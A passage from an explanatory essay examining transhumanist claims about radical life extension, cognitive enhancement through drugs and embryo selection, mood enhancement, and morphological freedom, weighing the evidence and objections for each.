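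All this shows that people will pay a great deal not to die soon, but Bostrom concedes that it doesn't show they want to live to 150. When asked how long they want to live, many people name an age between 85 and 90. In one survey only 27 per cent wanted to reach 100, yet later in the same survey 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without cigarettes, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people use the first question to show they have made peace with death, but see the second as a real choice. People may also picture the extra years as frail ones. When a more recent survey guaranteed perfect health, people chose a span close to the longest on record. *A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity*, a post on the life-extension advocacy blog Fight Aging!, treats this answer as timid. A healthy life of about 120 years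 would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but it is far shorter than living for centuries.

Bostrom gives more weight to the opinions of the old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time to live in excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who spoke for them expected them to give up more. Bostrom compares this with paraplegia, which many able-bodied people say would make their lives not worth living, although most people who become paraplegic find otherwise. He argues that if healthy people at every age so far reached want another year, the view that many could benefit from far longer lives is hardly radical.

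He admits that this isn't a proof, and that people near death may be poor judges if their fear of it is irrational. Someone could also want one more year, again and again, without wanting the whole life that results, just as a guest who accepts one more drink each time the host offers may regret the evening.

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) values extra years mostly for the growth they would allow. It argues that seventy years is often too short to finish one large project, and that nobody knows what Beethoven or Goethe would have become with another two centuries of vigour. Bostrom allows that they might have become grumpy old men who talked only about their youth.

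### The dragon

Bostrom's best-known argument for ending ageing is a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2004), about a dragon that demands ten thousand elders a day, then eighty thousand, then a hundred thousand. Orators say the dragon has its place in nature. The king builds a railway to its mountain, and administering the tribute takes up a seventh of the economy. When scientists find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, the king is busy hunting a tiger that has killed one farmer. At a public hearing, his adviser on morality calls it a blessing that life is finite, and a small boy says he wants his granny back. The king then pays for a missile, which takes twelve years to build. By then the boy has grown up, and his father is among the passengers on the last train to the dragon. The missile kills the dragon minutes after the train arrives, and the king asks why they started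 so late.

Bostrom argues by analogy. The people in the fable have compelling reasons to kill the dragon, and our situation with ageing is the same in every morally relevant way, so we have compelling reasons to end ageing. He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, or just over 100,000 a day, which is about the number in the dragon's final demand. He complains that the United States also spent a seventh of its income on health care, nearly all of it on care and on individual diseases.

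The fable is effective against the idea that people should accept ageing because it is natural and happens to everyone, since both were true of the dragon. It is less useful as a guide to what would follow if ageing were stopped. Bostrom's elders are as vigorous as the young until the train comes, so killing the dragon leaves them just as they were. Ageing happens inside the body, so doctors would have to change how every organ works over time to stop it.

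### Ten halvings

After about the age of 30, a person's risk of dying within the year rises steeply and regularly, as the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, puts the rise at about 10 per cent for each year of age in the range where most people die. At that rate the risk doubles in a little over seven years, while a rise of 9 per cent, which makes the arithmetic simpler, doubles it in about eight.

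If a new medicine halved the death rate at every adult age, a woman of 70 would run the risk of dying that a woman of 62 runs today. Everyone would have the risk of someone eight years younger, and so would live about eight years longer. Each further halving would add another eight years, so adding 80 years would take ten halvings. Death rates would have to fall about a thousandfold, making a man of 110 as unlikely to die within a year as a man of 30 is now.

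| Cut in the death rate at every adult age | Years of life added |
|---|---|
| A quarter | About 3 |
| A half | 8 |
| Three quarters | 16 |
| 90 per cent | About 27 |
| 99 per cent | About 53 |
| 99.9 per cent | About 80 |

With de Grey's 10 per cent, the last row would need eleven halvings, a cut of about two thousandfold. The calculation also assumes that every death rate rises with age, which isn't true of accidents and murders. If those kept killing one person in 2,000 each year, they would reduce the 80-year gain by roughly five years. The calculation also assumes that the doubling continues past 105. Some demographers think the risk levels off there. If so, deep cuts would add more years than the table shows.

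Curing diseases one at a time therefore gains surprisingly little. If heart disease, cancer and stroke caused three quarters of deaths at every age, abolishing all three would add 16 years of life. Slowing ageing itself would do more. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years from the age of 30 instead of every eight, a person who would have died at 85 could expect to reach about 124, even with the same risk at 30. The public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky, a critic of anti-ageing salesmen, and two co-authors made the same comparison in 2002. Bostrom (2005) quotes them in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life extension* as saying that the benefits of slowing ageing would far exceed those of eliminating heart disease, cancer, stroke and the other diseases of age.

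### Escape velocity

De Grey, who studies the biology of ageing, argues that medicine does not have to make the whole cut in the risk of death at once. A woman of 60 only needs therapies good enough to keep her well until better ones arrive. Her risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine lowers the risk at every age by about the same proportion each year, she gets older without becoming more likely to die. If medicine improves faster than that, her remaining life expectancy grows as time passes. De Grey calls this threshold rate of progress actuarial escape velocity, though most people now call it longevity escape velocity. He compares ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet pack, where a weak push only delays the landing.

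In his example, the first therapies add 30 per cent to healthy life. That gives their users about 20 more years, in which scientists can develop a second generation of therapies, and each generation allows time to develop the next. People slightly too old for the first therapies would already be frail when they arrived and would die at perhaps 110, while those a little younger would never become frail. He concludes that if progress continues, the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

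Escape velocity requires life expectancy to rise by more than twelve months a year, far faster than anything on record. According to Bostrom, life expectancy in the best-performing country rose by about three months a year for 150 years, and much of that came from preventing deaths in childhood, which doesn't extend the life of someone who is already 60. The faster pace would also have to last, because cutting the death rate by a tenth every year takes 66 years to reduce it a thousandfold. De Grey's idea spreads the ten halvings over a lifetime, but all ten are still needed.

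Aubrey de Grey thought repair would make far longer lives possible. Doctors would periodically remove the damage that builds up in cells and tissues, rather than slow its buildup. He listed seven kinds of damage. In 2004 he expected that, with about $100 million a year in funding, scientists would probably triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. He warned that the date could be badly wrong, and ten years later no one had produced such mice.

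### The dispute over this century

Olshansky and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which examined deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the countries where people live longest. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair says that average life expectancy rose over those years but maximum lifespan did not. Gains were also slowing, and deaths were concentrated in a narrower range of ages. The German journal sportärztezeitung reports the forecast that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. The team concluded that radical life extension is unlikely this century unless someone can substantially slow the biology of ageing.

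Advocates of life extension focused on that condition. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that past trends reflect medicine that treated the symptoms of ageing, so they reveal little about treatments aimed at its causes. It concedes that none of these treatments is in widespread use. Lifeboat Foundation's *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* similarly notes that the paper is about life expectancy, not radical extension. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The arithmetic of halvings supports Olshansky on ordinary medicine, and both sides think larger gains depend on acting on ageing itself. We can't predict from past death rates whether that will work.

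Most of the evidence that people might live far longer comes from animals. According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, a 2025 essay, silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, and clearing out worn-out cells has lengthened the lives of other animals. Such results may not carry over to people. Even de Grey expects eating less, one of the oldest ways of extending animals' lives, to give long-lived species a proportionally much smaller gain than rodents.

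Cellular reprogramming has now been tried in a human patient. Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing that four genes can return adult cells to an embryo-like state. Doing this in a living body can cause tumours. Partial reprogramming uses the genes more sparingly, so that an old cell behaves like a young one while remaining the same type of cell. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators reversed vision loss in old mice, and in mice with glaucoma, by activating three of the genes. Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* in June that Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, had treated its first patient for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

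The trial will take up to 18 people (DeepTech, *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善*, 2026). A doctor injects a virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic for eight weeks, which switches the genes on. In October the company announced results for the first three patients, who received the lowest dose. The treatment appeared safe, and two of the three showed early signs of better vision (Park, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, 2026). Nobody yet knows whether the improvement will last once patients stop the antibiotic. The next group will receive three times the first group's dose (红星新闻, *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功*, 2026).

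Three patients are too few to show much beyond the absence of quick, serious harm. Even complete success would only restore some sight, which anyone would count as treatment. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it is "not looking at whole-body rejuvenation" for now, though it hopes to get there. Going from an eye to a whole body is a large step, because partial reprogramming might turn some cells cancerous. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, raises the worry that a body is too integrated for anyone to hold back its ageing without serious side effects.

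If treatments of this kind do work throughout the body, they will be hard to limit to preventing disease. As *Tragedy and delight* (2011) describes the dilemma, slowing ageing would prevent suffering on a scale perhaps comparable only to antibiotics, but it would also lengthen life, perhaps to 150 years. People could not choose one effect without the other.

### Tedium

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a life without end would be unbearable. His 1973 essay discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take it again. Williams still thought death was bad, because it frustrates desires that give people a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. But these desires belong to a particular character. If Elina's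 character stays the same, then sooner or later everything that could matter to someone like her has already happened. If it keeps changing, it is unclear why she should now care about the life of the later person. The second half of this dilemma depends on whether a person survives great change, which a later section discusses.

Critics have mostly attacked the first half of Williams's argument. Blackford reports Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that the fear of boredom may reflect Williams's temperament more than the human condition. He also reports Richard Momeyer's fuller reply that the world is varied enough to keep supplying new experiences, and that repetition need not bore because desires such as hunger and sexual desire renew themselves. Momeyer adds that we should not assume these drives would fade, since they fade now partly because people age. Fight Aging!'s *Anders Sandberg on Working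 Towards Radical Life Extension* quotes Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher, who contrasts his 105-year-old grandmother, still pottering on, with people who feel suicidal about Sunday afternoons.

Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which satisfaction with life rose slightly between people's twenties and their eighties. This is some evidence that tedium does not set in within present lifespans, though it can't show what happens at 300. Williams's argument, however, concerns endless life. A healthspan of 150 years, or even a thousand, is finite, and nobody has a treatment that would make death impossible. Bostrom also points out that being able to live longer would not oblige anyone to do so, and Elina herself could stop. Tedium may therefore give some people a reason to stop extending their lives, but it is a weak reason to prevent others from starting.

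### Numbering our days

Leon Kass's objection also applies to finite extensions. He thinks mortality makes life serious, and that people who expected to live indefinitely would put things off and care less about what they did. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (Levin, 2024) quotes his central claim: "To number our days is the condition for making them count." Kass also believes people long for a completeness that no amount of extra time could supply. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued more cautiously that a known limit "may even be necessary" as an incentive. He added that people who lived endlessly would either lose their past, and with it their identity, or live only in the past.

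The adviser in Bostrom's fable borrows phrases almost word for word from Kass, including the one about finitude as a blessing. The parody is unkind, but it contains an argument. The dragon also limited everyone's days, so if such a limit makes days count, the dragon was doing people good. Yet hardly any reader wants it back. Kass could reply that a limit at 80 is a blessing and one at 40 is a curse, but he would then need to explain why 80 is right and 150 is not, since someone who expects to die at 150 also knows her days are limited. Blackford adds that talk of finitude leaves out the harm ageing does. People function near their peak for only a couple of decades, and the decline that follows takes away things they enjoy, much as death does.

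Some transhumanists share part of Kass's concern. Levin cites Steve Fuller, who thinks that breaks with old ideas have often needed new generations unburdened by their elders' experience. Sandberg answers that professors and chief executives might need term limits, as politicians do.

Levin opposes the pursuit of agelessness but thinks neither Kass nor his opponents can prove their case. Drawing on Immanuel Kant, she argues that human beings can conceive of their own existence only as finite in time, so they cannot compare an ageless life with their own. A government that spent scarce public money on the supposedly better one would therefore be acting irrationally. Her argument is a fair warning against promises of perpetual bliss, but it has less force against the wish for each additional year. A woman who is healthy at 90 and wants to be healthy at 91 doesn't have to imagine living forever,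 and at every moment of an ageless life she would have lived a finite number of years.

### Timid people and trial subjects

According to Blackford, Agar and de Grey, who are otherwise opponents, both predict that people who did not age would become extremely afraid of death. Someone whose risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, would live for a thousand years on average. Most of her remaining risk would come from accidents, many of which she could avoid by staying at home. De Grey admits to a fear of driving, and he expects people to shun dangerous but necessary jobs as soon as they believe rejuvenation is coming.

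Blackford finds the prediction speculative and suspects that de Grey's fear of driving is a personal quirk. Present behaviour gives the prediction little support, because young people have the most years to lose and are often the most reckless. Still, no one has ever had a thousand years to lose, which is a much larger stake than sixty.

Agar also objects to how researchers would have to test the treatments. In *Humanity's End* he argues that the poor would serve as trial subjects. People with money can wait for a safe version, while someone who needs the fee for taking part may not feel able to. If Agar is also right about timidity, the long-lived would be the last to volunteer. Who gets the finished treatment is a separate question about equality.

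The glaucoma trial avoids most of this problem. Its subjects already have a disease that current treatments slow but cannot reverse, they may benefit from the treatment, and a serious mistake in the eye is less likely to kill them. But a trial like that can't show that a treatment lengthens life. To show that, researchers would have to treat the whole body in healthy people and follow them for decades, while some perhaps developed cancers they would otherwise have escaped. Agar's objection is strongest at that stage. It is a reason for strict rules about recruitment and pay, and for refusing to hurry, which conflicts with the urgency of those who count 70 deaths a minute. Bostrom's fable includes some of this caution. A week before the launch the missile is ready, but the king sends the engineers back to check everything again, although he knows that seven hundred thousand people will die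 because of the delay.

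## Greater intelligence and better moods

Bostrom's other two posthuman capacities are cognition and emotion. Having them would mean thinking or feeling far better than any living person does, which is harder to imagine than living fifty more healthy years.

Transhumanists make a modest claim and a bold claim about cognition. The modest claim is that technology could make people better at what they already do, such as remembering names, mastering languages as adults and following long arguments. The bold claim is that there are things no human now alive can understand, but that enhanced people could. Drug trials and genetic studies can at least partly test the modest claim, while support for the bold one comes mostly from an analogy.

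### The chimpanzee analogy

Bostrom points out that chimpanzees aren't intelligent enough to understand what it is like to be human. They can't grasp our ambitions, our philosophies or the subtleties of our friendships, and presumably they don't realize this. He suggests that people may be similarly unable to understand what it would be like to be posthuman. He also raises the possibility that philosophers have never settled the big traditional questions because human beings aren't clever enough.

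The limit he has in mind is like our inability to visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all, because we lack the brainpower. He doesn't suppose that posthumans would have concepts no finite sentence of our language could express, or that their minds would do anything a computer couldn't.

These limits make the claim easier to believe, but they weaken the comparison with chimpanzees. No amount of teaching would make a chimpanzee understand a mortgage, but mathematicians can calculate the volume of a 200-dimensional sphere and prove theorems about it without being able to visualise it. If our language could express whatever posthumans know, a patient person with enough paper might work through it line by line, as students work through proofs they would never have found. The physicist David Deutsch similarly argues that people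 can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, and are limited only by speed and memory.

Bostrom could reply that following every line is different from understanding the whole. A student can check each step of a proof and still not know why the theorem is true, and a proof of a million pages would take her more than a lifetime to check. Much could therefore be beyond our understanding in practice. The analogy with chimpanzees doesn't establish that anything actually is, but it shows that one species can be unable to grasp another's concerns. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, and Bostrom claims little more.

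### Stimulants and modafinil

People who want a sharper mind today mostly turn to drugs that doctors prescribe for something else. Methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, and d-amphetamine treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy awake. Journalists have called these drugs "brain steroids", and according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, such language has given people an exaggerated idea of what the drugs do.

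*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of the three drugs. In each study, healthy adults who were not short of sleep took a drug or a placebo before laboratory tests of memory, attention or self-control. To compare results across different tests, the researchers divided the difference between the average drug and placebo scores by the spread of the scores. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

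Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall. Its one reliable benefit was an improvement of 0.28 in updating, the ability to keep track of information as it changes. Methylphenidate's overall effect was 0.21, with 0.43 for recall, 0.42 for sustained attention and 0.27 for holding back an unwanted response. D-amphetamine had no reliable effect on anything. Modafinil's overall effect would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, and methylphenidate's effect on recall, the largest reliable one in the analysis, would move them to about the 67th.

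The true effects may be even smaller, because more than twenty published papers lacked usable figures and many of them reported no benefit. However, Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katharine Brem, whose own review was more favorable to modafinil, argue in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015) that many of the tests are too easy. Healthy people do so well on them without a drug that the tests cannot show an improvement, and the benefits look stronger when the tasks are complex. Roberts and colleagues partly addressed this objection by using the hardest version of a task whenever a study reported several. They could not say much about long-term use, because the studies covered only the hours after a dose.

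Computer training, exercise and sleep may work as well as drugs. The 2015 review *Pills or Push-Ups?* compared them with caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil, and found the drugs no more effective. It also cites an earlier estimate of 1.4 for an effect of methylphenidate, more than three times the largest in the later analysis, which suggests treating any single estimate with some caution.

These drugs may do so little for healthy people because all three act on dopamine and related chemical messengers in the brain. Some researchers think performance rises with the level of these messengers only up to a point, then falls. If they are right, people who start below the best level gain most, as many patients with ADHD seem to, while people already near that level gain nothing and may get worse. Drugs of this type would then bring people closer to the best their existing brains can do, but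 a higher dose would not take them past it.

Transhumanists don't have to defend pills, though. *Recognizing the Diversity of Cognitive Enhancements* (Veit, Earp and colleagues, 2020), a commentary with Bostrom, Sandberg and Savulescu among its nine authors, argues that enhancements differ too much for any general verdict. Disappointing results from stimulants are weak evidence about choosing genes or about the brain implants discussed in the next section.

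### Choosing among embryos

During *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and researchers add these effects up to make a polygenic score, a prediction of how someone will do on tests. Parents with scores for ten embryos can choose to transfer the highest-scoring one first. This changes which child the parents have without making anyone cleverer, and later sections take up the ethical questions it raises.

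The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

expected gain ≈ M × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score raises expected IQ by M × 15 × √(R²/2). M is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to be above the embryos' average, which is 0.85 for three embryos and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation of IQ is 15. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score explains, and it is halved because siblings differ genetically only about half as much as unrelated people do. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

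Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. M, the expected top score in standard deviations above the embryos' average, is only 2.51 for a hundred embryos and 3.24 for a thousand. By the geneticist Sasha Gusev's figures, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about ten months of education, and choosing the best of a thousand would add about twenty.

Comparisons between families exaggerate how much the scores explain, because a score also picks up the advantages of growing up with certain parents, which embryos from one couple all share. Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses comparisons between siblings instead. He estimates that the best published score for IQ explains 4.9 per cent of the variation and that no score of this type could explain more than 14 per cent. Even at that ceiling, choosing the best of ten embryos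 would gain about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which a person's result typically changes on a retest a month later.

The company Herasight has since reported a much better score. According to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, it explains 16.4 per cent of the differences in a reasoning test among participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher, equivalent to an R² of about 12.6 per cent. The gain from choosing among ten embryos would again be about 6 points. Because the test is short and imprecise, Herasight's researchers also estimated the score's link with the underlying ability. They put it at 0.448, equivalent to an R² of about 20 per cent, which would make the gain about 7 points. Herasight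 keeps how it calculates the score secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check these figures.

### What the companies promise

Companies describe these gains in ways that make them sound larger. Herasight claims an average difference of 8.5 IQ points between three embryos, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*. This may be the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which the company's research implies is about 8 points. If so, the figure is not false, but the best embryo would be only about 4 points above the average of the three, and that is the gain parents could expect over picking at random.

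Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, on offering parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". This too could be compatible with a gain of 6 IQ points. On the IQ bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a score at Gusev's ceiling would raise the chance to about one in 250, almost three times as high, but the other 249 children would still score below 145. Gusev makes the same point about disease. Selection that lowers body mass index by about a point could nearly halve the number of people above a cut-off of 40, yet people who moved from 41 to 40 would still have almost all the same health problems.

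A third company, Heliospect, offered a service that would add around 3 to 7 points, according to *How to Make Superbabies*, a post by advocates of genetic enhancement. This range is consistent with the formula if the parents have enough embryos.

Many IVF patients have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, puts the usual number at around five, and some of those won't survive freezing or implant in the womb. Using the best genetic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would have gained about 3 IQ points. When Gwern modelled two real groups of IVF patients, allowing for these losses, the gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Better scores would raise those figures but would not prevent the losses. Research for *PEStimate*, an online calculator for disease risk, likewise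 found that earlier models had overestimated the benefits of selection by ignoring embryos that are never born.

Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. The first baby born after this general kind of selection was born in mid-2020, so no one can yet compare the predictions with how the children turn out as adults.

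### Repeated selection

The projections that interest transhumanists most involve repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could gain at most about 11.5 IQ points. This assumes a genetic score that explains half the variation in IQ, far more than any current score does. The table shows the formula's results for the various estimates, rounded to the nearest point.

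| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 per cent: published score, from Gusev | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 12.6 per cent: Herasight's score, on test results | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 14 per cent: Gusev's ceiling | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 per cent: Herasight's score, corrected for test error | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 33 per cent: Gwern's ceiling | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 50 per cent: Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 6 | 12 | 19 |

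Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Gains could accumulate over many generations. They estimated that if parents in every generation chose the best of ten embryos, the total gain would be at most 65 IQ points after five generations and 130 after ten. Ten human generations normally take 250 years or more.

Iterated embryo selection would do it faster. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again, implanting an embryo only after many rounds. In theory this could raise a trait by several standard deviations within a fraction of a human lifetime, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Gwern thinks the method is still distant, since scientists would have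 to guide cells reliably through every stage of development in every generation. Herasight sees a nearer-term use for laboratory-made eggs in giving couples more embryos to choose from. The company's Jonathan Anomaly calls the technique a priority for this reason in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

A gain of 130 points would be about twenty times the gain from one round using the best current score. Whether it would make someone posthuman is hard to judge from IQ, which ranks people against one another. The bell curve that defines IQ implies that the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so 230 would be well beyond anyone alive. But nobody could design a test to measure it, because there would be no one to compare that person with. The projection also assumes that variants which make small differences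 among living people would keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. This sometimes happens in animal breeding, where repeated selection has produced chickens that grow several times as fast as their ancestors, though often with worse health.

One round of selection produces a much smaller gain. A child who would have had an IQ of 100 might have 106, and about a third of people already score higher than that. This is moderate enhancement in Agar's sense, and a worried parent could buy it without being interested in transhumanism.

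These gains also don't tell us whether some kinds of understanding are closed to us. People who write intelligence tests keep questions that some people get right and others get wrong. They would drop a question that nobody could answer, because it wouldn't help to rank anyone. A genetic score built on such tests can therefore predict only who will do better at things that some people can already do. If researchers ever raised children produced by iterated selection, they would see whether those children were merely much quicker than everyone else. An understanding closed to the researchers would be harder to recognise, and they might have to infer it from results, such as medicines that worked for reasons they couldn't follow.

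### The set point and Pearce's programme

Transhumanists also expect people to feel better. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people's usual level of happiness seems to depend largely on their genes. Good and bad events change their mood for a while but have little lasting effect. Bostrom thinks lasting joy belongs to those born with "a temperament that plays in a major key".

Psychologists call the level of happiness to which people return their set point. In 2006 Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon revised the idea because long-term studies had shown that some people's usual level changes permanently, for instance after they lose a job. Genes still account for a substantial part of the differences in well-being between people. If Bostrom is even partly right, higher pay or a better house will do less for most people's happiness than they hope, and a change in their biology might do more.

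The philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom. His online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Better mood drugs would come first, followed by genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. Pearce includes animals because he is a utilitarian and thinks suffering is bad whoever feels it.

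One objection is that pain is useful. Someone who felt nothing when she touched a hot stove would injure herself, and someone who was always blissful would have no reason to do anything. Pearce answers that the difference between better and worse feelings guides behaviour, and that both could be pleasant. He calls such differences gradients of well-being. Touching the stove would feel much less good than not touching it, so a person would still pull her hand away. She would also keep her tastes and attachments. If she preferred one friend's company to another's, she still would after all her feelings had become more pleasant.

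The answer is coherent, but nobody has shown that a brain could work this way. Bostrom takes up Pearce's idea more cautiously. He suspects that humans today can be only so happy before mania or some other imbalance makes them lose touch with reality, and that differently built minds might be happier without this happening. An experience that would overwhelm us might seem only "spicy" to them. He takes no firm stand on whether such levels of pleasure are possible.

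Bostrom also thinks there may be emotions that our species has not evolved the nerves to feel, and compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. This analogy is better evidence than the chimpanzee one, because nearly all children grow up to understand the fuss, and their reports show that a mind can miss something valuable without noticing. But children and adults are both human, and no one has felt a posthuman emotion and described it.

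Pleasure and emotional capacity can also conflict. Bostrom defines emotional capacity to include responding to events with fitting feelings, and the posthuman in his story can still be upset or angry when there is good reason. Suppose a woman with Pearce's improved biology loses her husband. She would feel less happy than the day before, but perhaps still happier than anyone alive today has ever been. Pearce can say that this drop serves every purpose of grief, since she misses her husband, talks about him and changes her plans. Many people would answer that grief has to hurt, and that she could not mourn him properly. If they are right, she has gained pleasure and lost some emotional capacity. Bostrom concedes that, beyond treating obvious illness, what counts as an emotional improvement depends heavily on one's values.

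No existing method has brought anyone near such a state. Bostrom himself says that billions of people pursue happiness and that arguably none of the methods they have tried works very well. Greater intelligence may not help much either. When Herasight's researchers compared siblings, those with higher genetic scores for intelligence were somewhat less neurotic and more satisfied with their friendships, but no happier in general. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect on happiness.

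The best support for any part of the programme comes from people who were born cheerful. They hold jobs, avoid injury and love their families, so a high baseline mood is clearly compatible with an ordinary life. Bostrom argues that having the temperament of the happiest people alive would already exceed most people's dreams. Giving everyone such a temperament would greatly change how people experience the world, and it would require nothing outside the human range. But cheerful people still suffer when they break a leg or lose a child, and Pearce wants to abolish that suffering too.

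## Changing or leaving the human body

Besides longer lives and better moods, many transhumanists want to be able to change the shape and material of their bodies, by adding senses, replacing limbs with better ones or giving up flesh altogether. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), Max More defined morphological freedom in a 1993 article as the ability to change one's body as one pleases. The methods he listed range from surgery and genetic engineering to uploading, which means copying a mind's processes into a computer. Nobody has much of that ability today. Anders Sandberg instead treats morphological freedom as a right, which people can have before the technology needed to use it exists.

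### A right to change, and to refuse

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, starts from the right to life, which forbids other people to stop us surviving, and the right to seek happiness. He derives the rest in steps:

1. People must be able to act in their own interest to survive. They also disagree about what happiness is, so each needs room to pursue it differently. The rights to life and happiness therefore imply a right to freedom.
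2. Someone whose body is under threat has to obey whoever threatens it. The rights to life and freedom are therefore worthless without a right to one's own body.
3. A person's happiness may depend on a bodily change, such as dyeing her hair or changing her sex. Freedom and the right to one's body therefore imply a right to modify that body.

Sandberg extends the last step to the brain. He argues that freedom of thought requires freedom of brain activity, so a ban on altering the brain could keep people from states of mind they might otherwise have reached.

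He arrives at a right against interference. If he wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but the right does not require anyone to help him get it. Compassion might still oblige others to help, and he suggests that a health service could guarantee everyone a baseline and leave further changes to the private sector. But the right alone does not entitle anyone to funding, whether for green skin or a wheelchair. The human right to assistive products that WHO cites is a claim to receive something, so a government could fully respect morphological freedom without giving a paralysed woman the equipment she needs to get out of bed.

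The right also covers refusal. Sandberg imagines an official who notices that disabled people cost the health service money and wants to cure them all, willing or not. He argues that a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refused as irresponsible. He also thinks that protection against coercion will last longer if the same principle gives people something they want, because laws that rest only on fear of a new technology will lose support as people get used to it.

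The third step of the derivation is the weakest. The second step protects people from others who would use their bodies against them, but that protection is compatible with a law against steroids. To rule out such a law, Sandberg needs a freedom to pursue happiness by any bodily means, and few people think the pursuit of happiness is unlimited elsewhere. Speed limits, for example, apply even to someone whose happiness depends on driving at 200 kilometres an hour. Sandberg nevertheless says that no social circumstances could justify overruling morphological freedom, which puts it on a level with the right to life. His steps support a weaker claim, a presumption that adults may change their bodies unless someone can show a good reason to stop them. That presumption would allow most of what transhumanists ask for, and liberal societies already treat tattoos and cosmetic surgery in roughly this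 way.

He limits the argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside some hard cases, including embryos and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. Pearce's programme consists largely of changes to those systems, and parents who select embryos are not modifying themselves. So the right applies more readily to new limbs and senses than to the proposals for greater intelligence and happiness.

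### New senses and new limbs

Sandberg's *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* names several people who have already used this freedom in unusual ways. Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colours, has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns them into vibrations he hears as notes. Todd Huffman had a magnet put into a fingertip so that he could feel magnetic fields. The performance artist Stelarc had surgeons build an ear on his forearm, though it can't hear.

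Harbisson's antenna is a crude substitute for colour vision, because an eye takes in the colours of a whole scene at once. The antenna also responds to infrared and ultraviolet light, which people with ordinary sight can't see, but it doesn't make him posthuman by Bostrom's definition.

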